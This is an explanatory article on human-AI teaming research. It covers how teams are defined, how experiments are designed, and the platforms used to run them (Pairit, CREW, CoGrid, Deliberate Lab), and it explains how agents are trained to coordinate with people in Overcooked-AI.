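# Human-AI Teaming Experiments: Research Platforms and the Problems of Measuring Collaboration

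## What counts as a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Older papers use the term "human-autonomy team". Researchers study these teams in games, flight simulators and online workspaces to find out whether an AI partner improves the joint result and what makes the partnership work or fail.

One of the simplest tasks of this kind is a tile puzzle. A Helper sees a target pattern of four tiles but cannot move any tiles. A Worker has 24 tiles to move, many of them lookalikes, but cannot see the target. The two can communicate only by typing messages. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people played a series of these puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already overtaken by then. Half the people were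 Helpers and half were Workers, and the model took the other role. The two depend on each other because the researchers withheld information from each side, not because of anything about GPT-4.1 itself.

### Four forms of interdependence

Interdependence is how much one member's results depend on what the others do. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) divides it into four forms borrowed from the psychology of human teams.

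| Form | How the work flows | Everyday example | Example with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each member adds to the result without interacting with the others | Four neighbours each rake one corner of a shared garden | – |
| Sequential | One member must act before another can | A plasterer finishes a wall, then a painter paints it | A model suggests a dog's breed from a photograph, then a person decides |
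| Reciprocal | Two members go back and forth | A writer and an editor pass a draft between them | A person and an agent cook in the video game Overcooked, each with access to different parts of the kitchen |
| Intensive | All members work together as a unit | Four people carry a piano down a staircase | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a reconnaissance mission |

The tile puzzle is reciprocal. The cell for pooled work is blank because Hughes and Habli found no experiment on it. This gap may not matter much, since people who rake separate corners depend on each other so little that they hardly count as a team. Reciprocal and intensive work are also hard to tell apart when there are only two members, and in practice "intensive" refers to groups of three or more.

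### Tool or teammate

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the software in a human-AI pair should be called a "teammate," and the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to argue for calling some machines teammates. The pilot trusts an autopilot with his life but thinks of it as part of the controls, and setting a heading is much like picking a floor in a lift. He would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman. The autopilot does one rigid thing that he can check, but flying with the drone means giving up control and believing that it will help when he needs help. Lyons and colleagues think people handle that kind of dependence with social habits that evolved for foraging and fighting in groups, and that people work more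 smoothly with a machine that can engage those habits.

The argument rests on a distinction between automation, which does a narrow job programmed in advance, and autonomy, which can direct itself to some extent and cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues concede that this distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder", since the machines are algorithms either way. The argument therefore depends on how pilots react, but its example of a reluctant pilot comes from a thought experiment rather than data.

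By contrast, Shneiderman (2021), a computer scientist who was already debating the point in 1997, expects "supertools" to win out over teammates and offers NASA's Mars rover control rooms as a model. His main reason is that people are responsible for what happens, so they have to be able to anticipate what the machine will do. He wants designs that keep the available objects and actions visible on the screen. Sarkar (2023) objects to the word "collaboration" because it credits the machine for the labour of the people who contributed to it, often on exploitative terms.

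*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a compromise modeled on working dogs. The person is a handler who gives the orders and bears the responsibility, and the AI is a lower-ranking partner, unpredictable enough to deserve some respect. The analogy settles who is to blame, but it doesn't help anyone decide which AI systems qualify as this kind of partner.

Other researchers have tried to settle the dispute by defining the term. In an often-cited 2022 review, O'Neill and colleagues listed five features of a human-autonomy team: a machine with high agency, communication, information about what the machine intends, interdependence, and shared mental models. (A shared mental model is shared knowledge of the task and of each other that lets members predict one another.) Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, thought this list focused too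 much on the machine and too little on the team. Their definition calls for a common goal, complementary capabilities, and roles that adapt as the work goes on, which excludes an AI that only fills one fixed role. It also calls for shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models, and trust.

A human-AI team's common goal is hard to identify. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assume that AI agents have no higher-order goals of their own, and that their designers may give them goals, such as profit, that the human members don't share. They add that employees also work largely toward goals their organisation sets. The comparison seems fair, since groups of employees still count as teams.

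Classifying real cases is a bigger problem. In their survey of 54 teaming studies, Hughes and Habli found that a strict reading of Berretta's definition would exclude 25. It would exclude 18 because the AI merely assisted a person who could have done the whole task alone, and in those studies the AI does seem more like a tool. It would exclude the other seven because the person and the AI did the same job, so neither had unique capabilities. Several of those seven used Rocket League, a video game of football with cars, in which the person and the agent pass the ball and either can take charge of it. But two human midfielders also have the same job, and it would be odd to say that they are not on a team. Hughes and Habli also point out that a generous reading of interdependence could include using a calculator.

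Including trust and shared mental models in the definition of a team also creates a problem for experimenters, who want to find out whether a given pair has them. If a pair must have trust to count as a team, nobody can study a team that lacks it. A definition that requires only interdependence and a shared goal avoids this problem but includes some uninteresting cases.

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, which ten researchers presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, offers a better approach. One of the ten, Greta Ontrup, had also worked on Berretta's definition. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research centre where Ontrup works, the paper separates what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. The answers to these three questions can differ. The paper is conceptual and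 has no new data, but it resolves much of the older dispute, because the pilot's unease about the drone concerns experience and Shneiderman's demand for human control concerns responsibility.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then asked them to review identical documents containing planted errors. Each manager was told that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference. But 23 per cent of the managers worked in organisations that already list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Among those managers, the "AI employee" label lowered the share of errors they caught by 7 percentage points compared with the "AI tool" label, a relative drop of 16 per cent. With the "AI employee" label, they also placed less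 of the responsibility on themselves and more on the AI. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that one manager described an agent named Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake, although nobody can discipline the agent. The experiment is reported in a preliminary draft and found a strong effect in about a quarter of the sample but none overall, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

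### How researchers set up the comparison

The label experiment randomly assigned which label each manager saw. This spread careful and careless managers roughly equally across the groups, so a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the label. But the organisations that put AI on their charts were not randomly selected. They tended to be large firms, often in technology or finance, with managers who were already keener on AI, and any of these differences might explain why the label mattered there and not elsewhere.

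Poelitz and colleagues used a between-subjects design for the tile puzzle, meaning they compared different people under different conditions. Each person was either Helper or Worker, and the Helper either did or did not receive snapshots of the Worker's board, which made four groups of ten. Pairs with the snapshots solved significantly more puzzles. However, with only ten people in each group, one or two unusually patient participants can shift the average.

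In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition, so researchers can compare each person's results across conditions and need fewer participants. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, from 2022, describes participants who monitored four agents on a target-spotting mission at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agents detected objects and the person had to work out whether each was friendly, neutral or hostile. At the highest, the agents labelled the objects themselves, and the person could overrule them. Because people improve with practice and also get tired, the researchers rotated the order of the levels from one participant to the next. This method, called counterbalancing, spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly over the conditions. It works less well for trust, because someone who has just watched an agent mistake a friend for an enemy will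 remember that in the next round, even if the level of autonomy has changed.

Many experiments also need all-human control teams, in which a person takes the AI's role. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether a team performed poorly because of the AI or because the task is awkward for anybody. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that, in comparisons of this sort in remotely piloted aircraft work, teams with a synthetic member coordinated worse, and the agents were poor at anticipating what others needed when something unexpected happened. Researchers can use an all-human control team to measure the effect of replacing a person with an agent. They also need solo controls to determine whether the mixed team beats the person alone (augmentation) or beats both the person alone and the AI alone (synergy).

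Some studies of human-AI teams use no AI. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the AI while the participants believe they are dealing with a machine. For the tile puzzle, a researcher in the next room would type the Helper's messages. This method lets researchers try out a partner that nobody can build yet, and script its behavior so that every participant meets the same one. But the hidden person understands things that a real system might miss, and may drift from the script without noticing. These studies therefore provide decent evidence about how people treat something they take for an AI, but poor evidence about how well an AI would do the job. They also require deception, so researchers owe the participants an explanation afterwards. In papers from before the era of language models, a fluent, flexible "AI teammate" may well have been a person.

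### Why solo measurements mislead

All of these designs share the difficulty that the person and the agent change each other's behaviour. In the tile puzzle, the code that let GPT-4.1 move tiles gave each tile an ID number, and people learned of these numbers only when the model mentioned them. Human Helpers then began using the numbers themselves, even typing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". The influence ran mostly from the model to the people, as GPT-4.1 kept to its own long descriptions of the tiles and adopted little of the people's shorthand. A researcher trying to measure only how these people give instructions would therefore also be measuring GPT-4.1.

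The cooking game Overcooked presents a similar problem. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments in a web browser, compares pairs of people with pairs of one person and one agent. The human pairs improved as they worked out a joint routine. In the mixed pairs, the agent could do most of the cooking by itself, and its high score hid whatever the people learned. People in these pairs also shifted from putting onions in the pot toward delivering finished dishes, but the score stayed the same and so did not reveal the change. Gupta and colleagues argue more generally that describing each member well is not enough to describe the team, because members adapt to one another.

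*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, found that researchers still examine performance most often. They also repeatedly study trust, coordination and shared understanding. Trust is a person's attitude that the agent will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Coordination concerns whether the members' actions fit together, and shared understanding whether they have the same picture of the task, the situation and each other. In the literature that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, 39 studies covered workload, 24 covered trust and 15 covered coordination, though workload describes the strain on a person more than anything between the members. Six covered shared mental models, which Berretta and colleagues make a condition of being a team.

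## How a research platform runs an experiment

To measure trust or coordination between a person and an AI agent, researchers need software that brings the two together, gives them a task and records what they do. They call this software a platform or testbed. On one such platform, Pairit, people and language models talk and write documents together in a web browser. In *Pairit*, Ju and Aral (2026) illustrate the platform with a small hiring exercise in which two people have to recommend one of two candidates, Alice or Bob, while an AI facilitator follows their discussion.

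### One session, from consent to export

The example covers only the matching and the discussion. With Pairit's other components added, a complete session would go roughly like this.

A participant arrives through a link, often from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The first page is a consent form. The researcher has already decided what Pairit will log and whether participants will learn that the facilitator is an AI.

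Participants then complete an intake survey, which might include questions about personality or hiring experience. Pairit stores the answers as variables that later steps can use. For instance, a researcher could give the facilitator gentler instructions whenever someone describes themselves as shy.

The platform assigns conditions at random as a page loads, out of participants' sight. Suppose half the pairs are to have a facilitator. Pairit can pick a condition purely at random each time, keep the conditions about equal in size, or shuffle them in blocks so that every batch of participants contains the same mix. In this experiment the researcher has to assign pairs rather than individuals, because two people in the same chat room are necessarily in the same condition.

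The participant then enters a waiting pool. Pairit takes people in order of arrival, and once it has two, it groups them and moves them to the discussion page together. If no partner arrives within the time limit, the participant goes to a fallback page, such as a solo task or an exit survey, and still gets full pay.

On the discussion page, the chat sits beside a shared document. The pair weigh Alice's stronger design work against Bob's longer time on the team, and draft their recommendation as they talk. The researcher decides whether the people, the agent or both can edit the document. This choice matters because a facilitator agent that can edit may end up writing the recommendation itself instead of only advising the pair through chat.

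A trigger makes the server call the language model when someone enters the room, after every message, or after every few messages. The researcher can add a reply condition, which makes the agent first assess whether it needs to step in. Besides talking, the agent can write in the document, end the chat once the pair agree, or change one of the session's variables. Those variables can determine which page comes next, so an agent allowed to change them can change the course of the experiment.

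A timer, visible or hidden, can end the discussion and send everyone to the closing survey. Afterwards the researcher downloads six files. One records each participant's path through the study, and the others hold the clicks and system events, the chat messages, the make-up of the groups, the survey answers, and the shared documents with their history down to the keystroke. For each agent turn, Pairit also logs the model's name and settings, its instructions, the conversation it received and its raw output. These files show whether a pair began leaning toward Alice before or after the facilitator spoke. To find out whether the facilitator caused the change, the researcher still needs to compare these pairs with the pairs that had no facilitator.

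### What the configuration file lets others check

The researcher describes the whole session in a single text file written in YAML, a format of indented names and values. Pairit turns this file into a graph in which each page is a point and each route from one page to another is an arrow. In the hiring exercise, the introduction leads to the waiting pool, and from there one arrow leads to the discussion and another to the timeout page. Where several arrows leave a page, conditions in the file determine which one the participant follows.

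Before launch, a program checks the file for duplicate names, malformed agent settings and routes to pages that don't exist. It catches errors that would leave participants stuck partway through, but it can't detect whether the facilitator's instructions favour Bob.

The best argument for defining an experiment in a single file is that people can read it. As Ju and Aral point out, the methods section of a paper rarely has room for every prompt, time limit and routing rule of a live experiment. If researchers also publish the file, a reviewer can read the exact instructions the agent received, and another laboratory can rerun the study with a different model or group size and everything else unchanged.

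So far, this is mostly undemonstrated. Ju and Aral cite large studies as evidence that the design works, including one in which 2,234 people from Prolific worked in pairs on advertisements. But that study ran on an earlier version of the software, and they acknowledge that the earlier studies can't run in today's file format without translation. In September 2026 they were still rolling out test access to outside laboratories. Anyone who repeats a study also needs ethical approval, participants and a paid account with a model provider. A researcher who wants something unusual, such as a custom game, has to supply it as a separate web page, and a reviewer would have to read that page's code as well.

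### Criteria for choosing a testbed

Sonalysts, an American company that makes military simulations, planned to build its own testbed for human-AI teams. When it surveyed researchers about what they wanted, several advised it to look at existing testbeds first. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) did so in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* and set out three dimensions on which testbeds differ.

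They consider interdependence the most important. A game can look cooperative without requiring players to cooperate. In Blocks World for Teams, players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Cooperation speeds this up, but one player could probably do the whole task alone. To study coordination, a researcher would have to change the game so that no player can finish the task alone.

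Relevance, the second dimension, is how directly the task carries over to the setting the researcher cares about. *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs* (El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that is highly relevant to one job, in which a human operator sets waypoints for a team of drones defending a restricted zone against intruders. The platform still simplifies flight to two dimensions, because the researchers care about the operator's decisions, not aerodynamics.

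The remaining dimension is how sophisticated an agent the testbed can support. Basic research on what makes people trust an agent may need sophisticated agents and high interdependence but only moderate relevance, while a trial of a particular product for a particular job may need high levels of all three. Asiala and colleagues found established questionnaires for rating interdependence but none for relevance or sophistication, so two researchers could easily rate the same testbed differently.

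They also condensed 289 survey entries into eight groups of practical features. Four concern the experiment itself: the task, the tools for writing new scenarios, the roles that a team can have, and how easily agents plug in. The other four are data collection, data processing, system architecture, and the time and money it takes to get started. The requirement that a task be easy to learn but hard to do well deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if participants spend most of the session learning the controls, their clumsiness can hide any effect of the agent.

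How much each feature matters depends on who is choosing the platform. Sonalysts wanted teams of at least four, which counted against two-player cooking games, but a psychologist who studies pairs would not object to that limit.

### CREW and its 50 trainers

Pairit suits tasks that are mostly talking and writing, while CREW, from Duke University, is for fast-moving games. CREW uses Unity, a commercial game engine, and lets several people and several agents play at once over a network. Each person can control a character, watch an agent and give it feedback, or run the session from the outside. The platform can also record voice, gaze, pupil size, brain activity (EEG) and heart activity (ECG) on a common clock (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024, *CREW*). A researcher could use these recordings to see, for example, whether a player's pupils widen just before the player takes control from an agent.

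In a demonstration of CREW, 50 people each trained an agent. Each session took about 40 minutes and began with ten minutes of cognitive tests, including reaction speed and rotating shapes in the mind. The person then rated the agent's behaviour while watching it play three games: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent that runs away by fixed rules. A neural network learned to predict the person's ratings from the state of the game and the agent's move, and the agent learned to choose the moves with the highest predicted rating. This method extends an older one, Deep TAMER, which its developers had tested with nine people on one game. CREW can run many sessions in parallel, and all 50 people finished within a week.

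Zhang and colleagues compared these agents with others trained for the same amount of time by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by the game's own score. For the 15 people with the best test results, the human-trained agents bowled about ten points better on average and learned to find the treasure faster. They did about as well as the others at hide-and-seek. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for all 50 people.

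Zhang and colleagues also found that people with higher test scores tended to train better agents, most clearly in the treasure game. If this pattern is real, it could help in choosing people to supervise agents. However, the analysis compares five tests and an overall score with three games and a total, and about one of these 24 correlations would look significant by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues draw no general conclusion from them.

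Training an agent by rating it is only one form of teamwork. The person coached while the agent played, so the two never had to divide up the work or anticipate each other's moves. All three games were for a single player, so the study didn't test CREW's support for larger teams. Its findings also rest on game scores and cognitive tests rather than on the brain and heart recordings that distinguish the platform. The study does show that a laboratory can get 50 people through a demanding real-time experiment in a week.

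### Training worlds, classic experiments and group chats

CoGrid and the Multi-User Gymnasium are for researchers who have trained an agent in a simulated world and want people to play with the agent. Normally they would have to rebuild that world as a video game first. McDonald and Gonzalez designed CoGrid for making grid-based worlds, such as a kitchen or a collapsed building. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns these worlds, or any others that follow one of two standard Python interfaces, into web experiments with instructions, a waiting room and surveys.

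The same CoGrid code runs in two modes. One runs 1,024 copies of the kitchen in parallel on a graphics card and simulates 5.6 million steps a second, which makes training quick. The other runs in a browser at about 450 steps a second, far more than a person needs. Because the person and the agent play by identical rules, the agent can't play badly because of an error in copying the game for human players. The main drawback is that the Multi-User Gymnasium has no chat. People and agents can coordinate only through their actions in the game, so it could not run the tile puzzle.

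*Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts classic experiments on how people work together at a distance, using language models as some of the participants. One of these experiments is Shape Factory, in which players make and trade shapes, and each needs shapes that others can make more cheaply. A researcher describes the game by its objects, the actions players can take, the rules that limit them and the views on each player's screen. Because the views are separate from the rules, the researcher can switch off the chat or hide a dashboard without changing the game itself.

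The platform is also designed to give an agent the same information and choices as a person in the same role. The match is only approximate. In Shape Factory, the person watched a live screen while the agents received a written summary every 15 seconds.

Two small studies tested the platform. In the first, 16 people played Shape Factory with five agents each, running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The people earned more on average without private chat ($406) than with it ($366), but earnings varied so widely that the gap could easily have arisen by chance. In the second, another 16 people each joined two agents to choose the best of three pilots for an airline, with the crucial facts divided among the three members. Yao and colleagues report a team accuracy of 16.7 per cent when the agents spoke up on their own initiative and 8.3 per cent when they waited for the person. With eight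 teams in each condition, neither figure can be the percentage of teams that chose correctly. The figures would match four and two correct votes out of 24, which is too few to conclude that initiative helped. The studies show that the platform can run both experiments, but they reveal little about how to design an agent.

Google DeepMind's Deliberate Lab is the platform most similar to Pairit. Both run live group discussions with language models, but in Deliberate Lab the researcher assembles the experiment on screen from ready-made stages, without programming. The models can join as ordinary participants or as mediators. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the platform's first year of public use, researchers created 597 experiments and participants joined 9,195 times. One of the largest experiments, which involved no AI, put 1,000 people in groups of four to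 test whether hiding gender changes whom a group elects as leader. The psychologist who ran it thought that building it elsewhere would have taken at least two to three months.

| Platform | Type of task | Number of players | Kinds of agent | Data recorded | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairit | Discussion, negotiation, shared writing | Any mix of people and agents | Language models from OpenAI or Anthropic | Chat, clicks, surveys, document keystrokes, agent prompts and outputs | Code public to read; studies run on the company's service |
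| CREW | Real-time Unity games | No fixed limit | Agents trained by reinforcement learning or human feedback | Game states, feedback, voice, gaze, pupils, EEG, ECG | Open source |
| CoGrid with the Multi-User Gymnasium | Grid worlds and other simulated games | Any mix of people and agents | Trained or programmed game-playing agents | States and actions at each step, surveys | Open source |
| Yao and colleagues' platform | Classic trading, decision and puzzle experiments | Varies; own studies had one person with two or five agents | Language models; GPT-4o in its own studies | Messages, trades and other actions, agent inputs and outputs | Open source |
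| Deliberate Lab | Group discussion, votes, surveys | Any mix of people and agents | Gemini, GPT and other language models, including self-hosted ones | Chat, survey answers, votes, calls to the models | Open source; the public site requires approval |

### Where platforms fail

**Network delay.** In many browser games, a server runs the world and each player's computer waits for updates. At 30 to 60 frames a second, a frame lasts about 16 to 33 milliseconds, and a message across the internet can easily take longer. The Multi-User Gymnasium can avoid the wait by running a copy of the game in each player's browser. When the partner's move is late, the browser predicts it, usually by assuming the partner is still doing the same thing. If the prediction is wrong, the game goes back to the last state that matched on both computers and quickly replays what followed with the correct moves.

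This technique, called rollback, comes from online fighting games. It works only if the same moves always produce the same result, so any randomness has to start from a seed that the computers share. With rollback, a player may briefly see a partner do something the partner never did, which could matter in a study of split-second coordination. McDonald and Gonzalez ran the worlds for their own published studies on a server, so those studies don't show how well rollback works with real participants.

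In group chats, early agents on Deliberate Lab replied to nearly every message, and they began to dominate the conversation as the models got faster. Qian and colleagues added an artificial typing speed, in words per minute, and a step in which the agent decides whether to respond. An agent's pace is therefore a design choice. If a study compares two models and one answers faster, people may prefer it for its speed rather than for what it contributes.

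One participant who leaves or stops paying attention can spoil the data of a whole group. In Deliberate Lab's first year, participants passed 75 per cent of the 527 attention checks it sent. Experimenters removed 393 participants over the same period. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 people to test their cooking game with an agent, and kept 23 after excluding those who barely moved or left the page for most of a round.

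Dropouts do the most damage when one condition loses more people than the other. Participants assigned a human partner have to wait for one, while an AI partner is available immediately. If impatient people leave during the wait, they disappear only from the human pairs, and the two groups are no longer alike despite random assignment. McDonald and Gonzalez addressed part of this problem by putting people in their human-AI study in a fake waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds before they met the agent. The delay also prevented an instant match from revealing that the partner was an AI.

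Some participants stay but hand the work to a chatbot. Qian and colleagues mention participants who paste in text from a language model, and users of Deliberate Lab have been developing ways to detect bots. Undetected chatbot use complicates any comparison with all-human teams, because some of a human member's contributions then come from an AI.

Pairit's agents run on models that OpenAI and Anthropic host. If either company updates or retires a model, a laboratory can't repeat the experiment, even with a perfect copy of the configuration file. The log preserves what the old model wrote, so others can check the analysis, but they can't find out how that model would have replied to a new group of people. Deliberate Lab can also connect to models that a laboratory runs on its own machines, and CREW and the Multi-User Gymnasium can use agents that the researchers trained themselves. Researchers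 can keep these models and agents indefinitely if somebody archives them.

Experimenters can also change the agent by accident. Deliberate Lab lets them edit the agent's prompt during a live session, which is useful in a pilot. In the real study, though, an edit could give two groups in the same condition different agents.

Many testbeds have been abandoned. Asiala and colleagues describe one from a Pentagon research programme that ended without success, another that its makers gave up before finishing it, and a third whose code never became public. CrowdPlay, a tool for letting people play games alongside agents online, lost its maintainers in 2025. Even popular tasks tend to get rebuilt instead of reused. Asiala and colleagues found five research games modelled on Overcooked, which variously involve onion soup, apple juice, salad, sushi and gathering ingredients. CoGrid's kitchen is another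 rebuild of the onion soup version. Each new version may differ in its layout, timing or controls, so a difference between two studies' results may come from the game rather than the agent.

Shared platforms don't end this habit by themselves. On Deliberate Lab, researchers built about 60 per cent of experiments from scratch, copied 27 per cent from existing ones, which may include their own, and started only 13 per cent from ready-made templates. Many of these experiments were trial runs. Of the 222 created in the last six months of the period, 74 per cent never had a participant.

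### Comparisons by interested parties

Most published comparisons of platforms come from people who built one of them. The papers on CREW, Pairit and the Multi-User Gymnasium each include a table of features, and in each table the paper's own platform is the only one with every feature. This need not be dishonest, because people build a platform when the existing ones lack something, and then compare platforms on what they added. For example, CREW's table has a column for physiological data, the Multi-User Gymnasium's has one for handling network delay, and Pairit's has a row for describing an experiment in a single file.

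Some of the statements about rival platforms are also wrong or out of date. Zhang and colleagues say Overcooked is unrealistic to build on because it is closed-source. The commercial game is closed-source, but they cite the research version, whose code Asiala and colleagues found publicly available on GitHub. Yao and colleagues describe both CREW and Pairit as environments for a fixed task, but CREW came with four tasks and tools for adding more. Their description of Pairit is more understandable, because they cite the earlier advertising study and wrote before Ju and Aral had published their account of the general platform.

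Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest in Pairit. Their paper discloses that they co-founded Pairium, which develops and maintains it. Their table, which they present as a summary of public documentation rather than a benchmark, omits CREW, the Multi-User Gymnasium and Yao and colleagues' platform. The Sonalysts review takes a customer's point of view, but it too scores one of Sonalysts' own games, Black Horizon, alongside the others. A researcher choosing a platform would learn more from a pilot with a dozen participants, including a few with slow connections and one who quits halfway, than from these comparisons.

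## What cooperative games show about trained AI partners

Researchers keep rebuilding the onion-soup kitchen from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test whether agents that play well with each other also play well with people. Most agents in this research are small neural networks that can play only one game and can't talk, unlike the language models of 2026. But researchers can train dozens of them with little computing power and observe exactly how a partnership breaks down.

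Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with the square in front, for instance to pick up an onion. Both players see the whole kitchen.

The five standard kitchens pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room, the players bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is closer to different things, so they do best if they divide the work accordingly. A counter divides Forced Coordination, with onions and dishes on one side and pots on the other, so neither player can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quickest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it, but newcomers may not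 think of this. Coordination Ring is the clearest example of how two good players can fail together.

### Which way round the ring

In Coordination Ring, a walkway one square wide loops around a counter in the middle. The onions are near the bottom left corner and the pots near the top right, so a cook can carry an onion to the pots clockwise or counterclockwise, and both routes are equally long. Either direction works as long as both cooks use it, as with driving on the left or the right. If they choose opposite directions, they meet head-on and one of them has to back up, because the walkway is too narrow for them to pass.

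Suppose an agent trains by self-play, with a copy of itself as the other cook. At first both wander at random. Then, by luck, they deliver a few soups while both are walking clockwise, and the training method makes the moves that led to those soups more likely. Because the partner is a copy, its habits change in the same way at the same time. After millions of steps, both cooks always walk clockwise, and the agent has had almost no practice with a partner coming the other way. Another training run could, by chance, end with both walking counterclockwise.

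This split also occurs in real training, though less neatly. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined agents trained separately by self-play. With an onion in the bottom left corner, some preferred to go up and others to go right. Carroll and colleagues saw their self-play agents repeatedly collide with people in this kitchen until the person gave way.

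In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents by self-play, each from a different random start. In Coordination Ring, an agent playing with its own copy scored 287 points on average, or about 14 soups. When agents from different runs played together, the average fell to 41, or about two soups. Researchers call this second test cross-play and use it as a quick check on zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training.

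Self-play has produced superhuman Go players, but it fails with human partners in a cooperative soup-making game. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why assuming perfect play is safe against an opponent but risky with a partner. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and picks the move that leads to 8 points if the partner plays correctly. The partner blunders, and they get 1, the worst possible result.

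### Practising with an imitation of people

If the problem is that agents never meet people in training, one remedy is to let them practise with a model that imitates people. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, playing in each kitchen. After discarding unfinished and very poor games, they had between 12 and 17 per kitchen, which they divided in half. They trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next in a given situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network became the agents' practice partner, and the other, the human proxy, was used only to test them. Using the same network for both would have made the agents look better than they were.

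Three of the agents used no human data. One learned by self-play, and another by population-based training, in which a group of agents play together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third was a planner that worked out the best plan for both cooks and assumed that its partner would follow it. The agents that did use human data were the imitator, an agent that learned by trial and error alongside it, and a planner that used the imitator's predictions.

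When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population-based agents struggled to match even the plain imitator, although they played very well with agents like themselves. The agent that had trained with the imitator did much better. The planners also had trouble when their models of the partner were inaccurate. One assumed a perfect partner and did badly because people play far more slowly than a perfect partner would. The other relied on the imitator's predictions and got stuck in loops when those predictions were wrong.

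Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitator did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Overall, it outscored the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01), and in some kitchens it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. The evidence is a little weaker than these p-values suggest, because the analysis counts each round as a separate observation, but the same person played several rounds and a good player tends to be good in all of them.

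The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with someone standing in the way. People noticed and learned to move. The proxy couldn't learn during a game, so it kept getting in the way. If they are right, testing with a proxy makes inflexible agents look worse than they would be with people.

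The experiment also did not show why practising with the imitator helped. It may have helped because the imitator resembles people, or merely because the imitator is erratic and so puts the agent in situations that a polished copy of itself never would. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, since population-based training should also provide variety, yet it failed. Most later work has still relied on variety, partly because recordings of people are expensive.

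### Training with many different partners

The best-known method of this kind is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It needs no human data. In the version that Kang and colleagues ran, it works as follows:

1. Train ten agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they pick up different habits.
2. Save a copy of each agent a third of the way through training, two-thirds of the way through, and at the end. This makes 30 partners, ranging from clumsy to expert.
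3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
4. Create a new agent. For each game, draw one of the 30 partners at random and let the two play.
5. Adjust the new agent so that moves that led to a higher shared score become more likely, then go back to step 4. Repeat this over millions of time steps.

In symbols, if $S(\pi, p_i)$ is the average score when an agent with strategy $\pi$ plays with partner $p_i$, then training looks for the strategy that maximises

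$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} S(\pi, p_i).$$

An agent that always walks clockwise will do badly with every partner that always walks counterclockwise, so it can raise this average by watching its partner and giving way. The unfinished copies from step 2 serve a different purpose because they hesitate and make mistakes, as a person new to the game would.

Later methods mostly change where the variety comes from. Kang and colleagues compared several of them with their own method, State-Blocked Coordination. In the table, the two scores come from games in Coordination Ring with only AI partners, and the last column is an average for games with people across all five kitchens.

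| Method | Source of variety in training | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play | Soups per minute with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 287 | 41 | 1.2 |
| FCP | Separately trained partners and their earlier copies | 159 | 166 | 1.4 |
| MEP | Partners that earn a bonus for varied behaviour as a group | 142 | 143 | 2.1 |
| E3T | A copy of the agent mixed with a random player | 181 | 98 | 2.6 |
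| GAMMA | Partners invented by a generative model of playing styles | 143 | 142 | 1.4 |
| CEC | Changing kitchens, with a copy as partner | 203 | 175 | – |
| State-Blocked Coordination | Partners that avoid certain situations | 333 | 316 | 2.9 |

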